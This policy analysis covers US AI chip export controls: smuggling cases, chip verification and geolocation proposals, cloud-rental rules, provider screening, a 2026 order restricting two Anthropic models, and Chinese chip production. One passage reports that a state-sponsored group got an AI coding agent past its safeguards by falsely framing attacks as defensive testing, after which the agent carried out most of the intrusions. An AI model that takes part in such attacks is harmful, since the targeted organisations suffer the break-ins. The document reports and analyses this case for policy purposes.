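American law enforcement appears to have officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling for the first time, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the new allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. The charges do not accuse Nvidia, which had already put Megaspeed on a list of customers it would not supply.

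The new indictment could move Epoch AI's estimate in either direction. In April Epoch AI counted the two cases separately because Megaspeed and the front company in the first indictment appeared to be different businesses with different suppliers, but the cases may overlap. If every missing Megaspeed chip was also in the Super Micro total, the estimate of alleged diversion would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Complete overlap seems unlikely, and the charges also make it more plausible that Megaspeed's chips went to China, which would push the estimate up.

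Prosecutors have since brought another case, not on Epoch AI's list. In October 2026 authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and an earlier one in Los Angeles, in which the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. In both cases, investigators traced the alleged exports through shipping and payment records months or years later.

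Courts have confirmed only a small share of the chips counted in Epoch AI's list. A plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China. Most of the rest comes from charges untested in court or from journalism. The total is therefore uncertain, but dealers in China were openly selling the chips, which suggests that smuggling is not rare.

### Universities and small shipments

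The cases so far mostly involve large orders. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller orders in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

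C4ADS also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. The total is about 0.5% of the value cited in the Super Micro charges.

C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips that the documents mention by name. They exclude servers that smugglers describe as something else, and CNAS cites news reports of shipments labelled as tea or toys. The C4ADS figures are therefore a poor guide to the total, but they show that a laboratory that wanted a handful of chips could still get them three years after the first controls.

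### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch AI's list includes two orders with both an estimated manufacturer's price and a resale price. Dividing the manufacturer's price by the resale price gives the compute the buyer got as a share of what the same money would have bought legally.

| Seller | Chips | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Mark-up | Compute for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
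| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | 106% | 49% |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | 78% |

The resale prices per chip were almost the same, at about $51,500 and $47,900, even though the two mark-ups were very different. A third broker, who called himself William, arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The mark-ups differ mostly because the manufacturer's prices work out at $25,000 a chip in one case and $37,500 in the other. The orders may have included different models or server parts, or the estimates may be rough. At these prices, a typical buyer may have got between half and three quarters of the compute that a lawful buyer would have got for the same money.

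On these figures, smuggling adds roughly $10,000 to $26,000 to the price of a chip. That is a serious cost, but it makes up a far smaller share of the price than smuggling does in the cocaine trade.

A Chinese company also cannot buy at the lawful prices charged outside China, so the relevant comparison is between a smuggled chip and the chips it can buy lawfully. Its main lawful option from Nvidia used to be the H20. Epoch AI says that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the American ban of April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing speed. That comes to around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, so a smuggled H100 at $50,000 was cheaper for the same computing speed. The H20 is better at running finished models than this comparison suggests, because that work depends heavily on memory, but a company training models had good reason to prefer the smuggled chip.

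Some evidence also suggests that chips were not especially scarce in China. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States. A severe shortage would normally push rents up, although weak demand or cheap electricity might also explain the lower prices.

### Why so many chips leak out

Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so a dealer there can advertise, take large orders and talk to reporters with little fear of the local police. No company has the power over these dealers that Visa had over the spammers' banks.

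Outside China, longer chains of sellers are harder to supervise. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell to many small resellers around the world. According to Oreskovic, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from his "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but Huang's description of the chain is accurate.

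Under American law, Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a reseller's diversion only if it had "knowledge" of it. Government guidance gives the word a fairly broad meaning. Sellers have to ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. But a front company with plausible paperwork may not raise any warning signs.

William's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The customer was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, but the visit was meant to check that the equipment was properly installed, not to enforce export controls.

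Foreign resellers are also liable under American law because "the law follows the goods", a phrase Avellar and Grunewald quote. The US government can fine them without help from abroad, but it needs a foreign government's cooperation to search company records or extradite a suspect. Chang and Shao, for example, are still at large.

BIS, the agency in charge, also has a small budget. In 2025 CNAS put it at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, partly because the agency's technology is out of date.

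CNAS argues that more enforcement would probably pay for itself, since several of the 2024 cases could each have brought a fine of over $200 million. But a front company may have no assets left by the time prosecutors act, so the money would have to come from larger companies that ignored warning signs.

Repeated orders should expose a disguised buyer, but only if the checks are independent. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, a co-founder of the seller was helping the buyer, and the same front company kept placing orders for about two years.

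### Inspections and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald set out ten ways to verify exports that they think the government could introduce within about a year. Some would improve the checks before a sale, for example by using software to search corporate records for a buyer's hidden owners. These would not have found Megaspeed's missing chips, because a company can look respectable when it buys chips and then resell them. Detecting resale requires someone to check the chips after delivery.

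On-site inspection is the most direct method. An inspector visits a data centre, compares serial numbers with a list and looks for signs of tampering. The dummy servers show that reading labels isn't enough, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the machines work. A working chip can also prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which is harder to fake than a sticker. But visits are expensive, and much less useful if nobody has recorded which chips should be there. BIS has records of licensed exports, but they don't show what remains at each site.

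Video inspections would cost less. Their main weakness is that AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. Inspectors can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

A more unusual proposal is for the government to pick chips at random from a register and give their owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Officials would check the chips and send them back. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study), so the disruption would be small.

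Random requests work well when a large share of the chips is missing. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips is missing and officials ask for *k* chips at random, the chance of including at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Megaspeed reportedly could not account for 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, or 37%, so a request for five chips would have had about a 90% chance of including a missing one. If only 1% had been missing, the chance would have been 5%, and officials would have needed to ask for about 300 chips to reach 95%.

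No such register exists. A complete one would have to include sales between foreign companies, and tracking those often depends on foreign governments. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. A signal in optical fibre needs about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server.

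Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both amounts are tiny compared with Nvidia's profits. Researchers have built a basic version of the software for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

The method is limited because reply times vary even among chips that are where their owners say they are. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the check over an ordinary 5G mobile connection, and replies from such chips took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. An inspector who accepts the slower replies has to accept them from every chip. Someone with a smuggled chip and a fast private connection could use that slack to make the chip seem to be in an approved country. Each spare millisecond allows the chip to be about 100 kilometres farther away than it seems. Hanoi is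 less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even two milliseconds could matter there.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a more precise system, with a radio built into the chip's package and a private 5G cell at each data centre. In their simulations, the system rejected every reply from a chip 300 kilometres away, while ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 kilometres. They tested a single device on an otherwise empty network, so how the system performs with thousands of chips is unknown. The design cannot be used on chips that Nvidia has already sold.

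The delay check also doesn't work when a chip is offline, either because it is in a crate or a warehouse or because its owner later disconnects it from the network. Officials would then have a reason to question the last registered owner, but the chip would go on working in China. Rajaraman and colleagues would prevent this by making the chip stop computing unless it regularly passed the check. That would be a much stronger control, but every lawful owner would also depend on the system working properly.

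Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined smuggler could evade any one of these methods. They recommend combining them, for example by using signal delays to choose which data centres to visit. They judge success by whether evasion becomes more expensive, which fits the cost-and-delay view of supplier controls rather than the exclusion view.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would turn some of these ideas into law by requiring exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

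The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" inspections would satisfy the bill, even without any signal from the chip. She says she has no legal training, but objects that a company with advance notice of an inspection could prepare for it. The Super Micro allegations support her concern. The bill also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

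The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and has called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own staff told him the requirements were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) gives their reaction, as he describes it, as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

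The Chip Security Act was not law as of 8 December 2026. Its best chance was to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, negotiators were considering adding three chip bills, including this one. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures. Congress had yet to pass the defence bill, whose House text is dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

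Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law at the end of 2026, its requirement might not apply until late 2027. It would cover only new exports, so hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled would stay in use until they became obsolete.

### Rich companies and small groups

For a well-funded Chinese company, the controls have raised the price of chips but have not made them unobtainable. The exclusion view is therefore wrong about the American controls so far. The pure futility claim is also hard to maintain, because buyers paid smugglers a substantial premium or spent billions of dollars on slower chips. The smuggler's premium is a loss even to a company that has never obeyed the rule.

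The controls may also have limited China's total AI compute. If smuggled chips are a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, China has only about 9% of the world's. Some of the gap with the United States would exist without the controls, since American companies have spent more on data centres and the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of the H20. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market, so nobody can calculate how many the controls kept out.

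Delay is harder to judge than price because the cases in Epoch AI's list give quantities and sometimes costs, but not how long customers waited. The list also leaves out attempts known to have failed. It can't show what fraction of would-be buyers succeeded, or whether a company that wanted 20,000 chips gave up after receiving 2,000.

There is even less evidence about small groups. The smallest sales in the list are six chips from a college student and 60 older chips from a merchant in Shenzhen, so quantities of that size do get through. At $50,000 a chip, eight would cost a group $400,000. But the known buyers are companies, universities and dealers, not terrorists or criminal gangs.

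American chip controls also restrict buyers mainly by country and ownership. They do not stop a small group in the United States or Western Europe from buying a server at the ordinary price. Such a group does not need a smuggler, so the smuggling cases do not show whether a seller would notice that the group was dangerous.

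## Cloud computing: can providers screen the people who rent chips?

A Chinese company that can't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a Malaysian data centre instead of smuggling them. It can send its data over the internet and download the finished model. Customs officers can't catch this because no chip crosses a border.

Since 17 November 2023, anyone selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. Until November 2026, however, the subsidiary could usually rent the same chips without anyone needing a licence.

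For a government, the big advantage of renting chips over selling them is that a cloud provider keeps the chips and can cut a customer off at any time, while a server builder can't recall a machine from China. That could make providers good gatekeepers if they can tell which customers to refuse.

### How much Chinese companies rent

TweakTown's *Loophole* describes an early report by The Information, whose sources said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States. The state-owned carrier China Telecom had reportedly made similar arrangements with other providers.

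More of this work moved to other countries after April 2025, when the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China. TechSpot reports that Chinese AI laboratories, including those of Alibaba and ByteDance, were leasing clusters of chips such as the A100 and H100 from non-Chinese operators. A data centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and to stay within the rules.

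Some of these arrangements are very large. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is Oracle's biggest customer, and their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may eventually reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. McQue reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that prosecutors have linked to smuggling, also sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

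*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis published by The Substrate, mainly concludes that nobody knows, but puts the likely figure at about 670,000 H100-equivalents if press reports are accurate. It also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that arrived at about a million. The lower figure is almost the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, but the two aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI counts chips that had arrived by the end of 2025, while the rental figure seems to include capacity that Chinese companies have not yet received.

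The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates that 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60%, which implies that China otherwise has about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that it has nearly 2 million, which would make the increase about a third. Either would be a large increase for a country whose chip supply is supposed to be limited.

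ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't do much better than these estimates unless providers must identify their customers. Rented compute should be fairly easy to measure because a cluster's operator invoices its customers, whereas smugglers hide from everyone.

### Why renting was legal

The main American export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers the export, re-export and transfer of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. When someone in Shanghai remotely uses a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, BIS took the view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it could not control cloud services.

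Some US rules could still apply to providers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that letting a foreign customer reach controlled technology over a network can count as an export. Americans who support certain foreign activities may also need a licence from BIS or the Treasury's sanctions office. But an ordinary Chinese technology company that rented chips to train a chatbot usually fell outside these rules.

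The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. At the end of July, it was awaiting a Senate vote. The bill would apply even to providers that were merely negligent about who was using their chips, so providers would gain little by not asking.

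In a statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), the bill's Senate sponsors said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for this kind of access. In November 2026 BIS found a way to act without the new law.

### The November rule

The rule controls the sale of chips to data centres that rent more than a threshold amount of compute to Chinese companies, but not the rental itself. It applies one step further up the supply chain, where the cloud provider is the chip seller's customer. A provider that exceeds the threshold may lose its supply of chips.

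The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers data centres that later change their customers. If a data centre buys chips to serve local banks and then starts renting them to a Chinese laboratory above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Providers must also check their customers for indirect Chinese ownership, a check that banks have performed poorly.

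Existing providers that miss the 90-day deadline for a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS says it will consider each application case by case, so the rule doesn't amount to a ban. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This resembles the pressure Visa put on spammers' banks, since even a data centre operator in Johor who doesn't care about American policy will want the next delivery of chips.

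The roughly 760 H100s that the rule allows, running at half speed, could do the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a model that would have been impressive in early 2025, though not one near the frontier in late 2026.

It could also try renting 700 chips at each of ten sites. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. To train one model on all 7,000 chips, the company would have to connect the sites, but if they belonged to unrelated providers, each provider would see only a customer with 700 chips and a lot of network traffic. Some operators are also likely to rearrange their compute lawfully, since Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers.

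Rental inside the United States may be a bigger gap. BIS describes its target as overseas data centres, and a chip that Oracle installs in Texas has not been exported. One passage in the rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement still depends on an export or a transfer abroad. If that reading is right, the rule would largely not cover the arrangement The Information described, in which ByteDance rents chips from Oracle in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could apply to it, because its definition of remote access covers any foreign person who uses a controlled item from a different location.

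### Rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement drew on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The proposal doesn't appear to have taken effect. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still treated export regulation of cloud access as a possibility. Three months earlier, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of Congress had introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill's provision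 for voluntary reporting would add little if reporting were already compulsory.

Voluntary reporting is weak because, as Kraakman pointed out, gatekeepers often have too little reason of their own to step in. A provider that reports its largest customer may lose the contract to a competitor that keeps quiet.

Some exporters already have stricter duties, but only for sales under the January 2026 policy on H200 licences. They must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent company is based there, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. They must also verify customer checks and limits on moving model weights.

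### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Providers already collect much of the information they would need, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari lists the kinds of chips a customer uses and for how many hours, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data they send.

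A provider can track how much computing a customer uses without reading the customer's files. Ansari describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An H100 chip running at half speed does about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer would reach that total after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. A warning at a quarter of the threshold would come on the sixth day.

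The customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work. If it uses five providers equally, each records only 20% of the total, and no warning goes off. The providers could catch this by sharing their records, but they are competitors, and some may be in countries that don't want them to share. Training across distant sites is also harder to run and may be slower.

Koonin objected that a provider can't tell AI training from a weather forecast. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. So Koonin is probably wrong about customers who aren't hiding anything. But nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

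Even a provider that can recognise training would also need to know what the customer is training, which may mean looking at its code or data. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or TikTok user sees next. ByteDance could lawfully rent a large cluster for this purpose, and then use it at night to train a language model. Companies train recommender systems too, so a classifier that detects only training would not distinguish the two uses.

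How much a provider can see also depends on what it sells. The Senate and House versions of the Remote Access Security Act differ in which services they cover, and the table compares the two using IAPS's descriptions.

| Service | What the customer rents | What the provider can usually see | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Bare machines | Chips, hours, power and network traffic | Yes | Yes |
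| Platform | Machines with managed tools for building models | The same, plus which tools the customer uses | No | Apparently yes |
| Software | A finished service, such as a hosted AI model | Questions and answers | No | Apparently yes |

The Senate version covers the services where providers see the least of what their customers do. It also leaves a loophole, because a company that can't rent bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms. Covering software would give BIS clear authority over access to AI models, and IAPS thinks Congress should set careful limits if it covers software.

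Somebody also has to check the providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits that compare a provider's total capacity with what it has supplied to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective but rather intrusive. They give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business. A capacity audit might expose a provider that exists mainly to serve one hidden customer, but it would have trouble detecting a customer that sublets.

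### Renting compared with buying

A front company has to deceive the seller only once to buy a server, but if it rents chips, it has to keep deceiving the provider for as long as it needs them.

Suppose a provider has a 10% chance each month of noticing that a customer has lied about its identity, and closes the account when it does. A six-month training run then has a 53% chance of finishing. If the monthly chance of detection is 30%, the run's chance of finishing falls to 12%. The same checks on a smuggled server would detect just as many false identities, but would not stop any of the training.

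This overstates the advantage, because developers save copies of a model during training. If the customer has downloaded the latest copy, it loses only the work done since then and can continue with another provider. Closing the account then means a delay and perhaps a lost deposit, much as losing a bank did for the spammers. The H200 licence conditions on moving model weights address this directly, but the provider has to notice the download and distinguish it from other traffic.

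Renting also helps evaders in other ways. A thief can use a stolen account from anywhere, without arranging freight or bribing warehouse staff. A criminal group needs far less compute than a company training a frontier model, so it can open twenty small accounts under different names, and none has to look unusual. A reseller can hide the final user even from a provider that keeps perfect records of its own customers. The November rule covers "indirect" access for this reason, but a provider still has to find out who the reseller's customers are.

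Providers outside the rules are a smaller problem than they first appear, because a foreign cloud company that ignores American law still needs someone to sell it Nvidia's latest chips if it wants to offer them. Companies that already have enough chips, or that use Chinese ones, have less to lose by ignoring the law.

### Screening the users of hosted models

Many people who want to misuse AI don't need to train a model. They can open an account with a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which keeps its model's weights on its own servers and charges customers to use the model. The company can refuse a customer and, unlike a cloud provider that only rents out machines, can also see what the customer asks for.

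AI companies already restrict some access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it offered Fable to everyone but limited Mythos to its Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also excluded companies more than half owned by entities from countries where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. This test resembles the ownership test in the chip rules, and a front company can try to evade it in the same way.

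A determined user can get past these checks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got Anthropic's coding agent to cooperate by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

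Anthropic therefore failed as what Kraakman calls a bouncer, because it let the spies in, but did better as a chaperone, because it could see what they were doing and reconstruct the campaign afterwards. A provider renting bare machines to the same group would have had to work from electricity readings and chip-hours instead. The detection still came too late for the organisations already broken into, and we can't tell from this case how many other campaigns went unnoticed.

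### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, within days of the launch, BIS ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

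Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. Separating them would have been hard even with more time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build these models into internal tools and automated agents, which can send a foreign employee's request to the model without anyone deciding to send it.

The legal basis was unclear. IAPS reports that the letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users. The letter applied to sending or taking a model out of the United States "in any manner". But when a customer in London types a question, only the answer leaves the server, and the weights stay there. If the letter covered only the weights, Anthropic could have left the service running for most customers. Anthropic evidently read it more broadly, as one would expect of a company that had just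 received an order from the Commerce Secretary.

Access came back in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department dropped the Mythos licence requirement for organisations on an approved list. Anthropic described them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the department removed the requirement for both models on 30 June, and that Anthropic restored Fable to customers the next day. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and on how it releases such models.

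The order had remarkable reach. One letter to one company ended access to two hosted models around the world in about a day, whereas BIS has spent years trying to keep chips out of China, and hundreds of thousands seem to have got through. A spy with forged papers lost access to the models along with everyone else, so the order restrained people who had no intention of obeying it.

But this was because Anthropic stopped serving all customers, not because it had found a way to screen them. If it had blocked only accounts that gave a foreign nationality, a spy using a stolen American account would have kept access, while an honest Canadian hospital would have lost it. The total shutdown avoided that problem by cutting off everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. Some of them were using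 the models to defend their networks.

The approved list was a more practical form of control because Anthropic only had to check whether an organisation was on it, rather than work out which of its many customers were dangerous. This could work for a model that a few hundred organisations need, but it would be very restrictive for a service for the general public.

It is also unclear whether the order prevented any attack during those 18 days. It covered two models from one company, so an attacker who could manage with something weaker could still use an older model, a competitor's, or one that anyone could download.

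## How long can chip controls hold?

A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips may eventually need fewer of them, or none. It could get there in five ways.

- Domestic production: companies in its own country make the chips, so a foreign seller's refusal matters less.
- Algorithmic progress: researchers find training methods that reach the same capability with less computing.
- Distributed training: the developer splits one training run among many small clusters, which makes the work harder to find but doesn't reduce the number of chips.
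- Distillation: the developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so avoids repeating much of the work behind them.
- Open-weight models: the company downloads a model that somebody else has trained.

Making its own chips would free China from dependence on foreign sellers, as an enrichment plant does for a state that wants a bomb. Algorithmic progress and distillation let a developer get the same product with fewer controlled chips, which is more similar to a drug maker switching to a different precursor. Distillation also requires access to a stronger model, so the company that hosts that model is another chokepoint.

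### Chinese chip output in 2026

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI compute production, so all Chinese designers together may make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year. Cambricon, a Chinese rival, was aiming for 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it depends on the same foundry as Huawei and faces the same memory shortage.

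The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than ten million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for this year's chips.

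| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 |

On these figures, a third of Huawei's chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Half use slower memory, which avoids the shortage but suits only some kinds of work. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but Huawei clearly can't yet make anything like 1.5 million chips with Chinese HBM.

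China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters sources who said in October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70% at the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix. CXMT planned to go ahead with production anyway, which suggests its customers are desperate.

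Chipmaking equipment imposes a different limit. Without EUV machines, Huawei's foundry, SMIC, can't print circuits as fine as TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay about this far behind until at least the end of the decade. But SMIC has enough factory capacity for Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them.

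More memory would therefore let Huawei make many more chips, but each would still be weak. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages let Nvidia produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still leave a gap of about 100 times.

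Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire gave a central estimate of 400,000 Huawei chips for that year and treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now thinks 800,000 was about right. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even on the aggressive assumption he expected Huawei to produce only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

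He also expected Huawei's first chip better than the H200 to arrive no earlier than late 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has since moved up the launch of a version of that chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. But an earlier launch doesn't give Huawei any more memory.

Epoch AI also models an optimistic scenario for China, in which Chinese memory makers expand enormously by 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but its output in that one year would roughly equal the 12 to 16 million or so H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

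### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

One objection to chip controls is that they destroy their own leverage. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's, so blocking the sale gives Huawei a customer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies on. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but others accept it too. McGuire, who rejects it, says fear of competition from Huawei was part of why the Trump administration approved H200 sales. Tang and Tran argue more carefully that each extra condition on sales may shorten the period in which China depends on American chips, and that the controls have leverage only while that dependence lasts.

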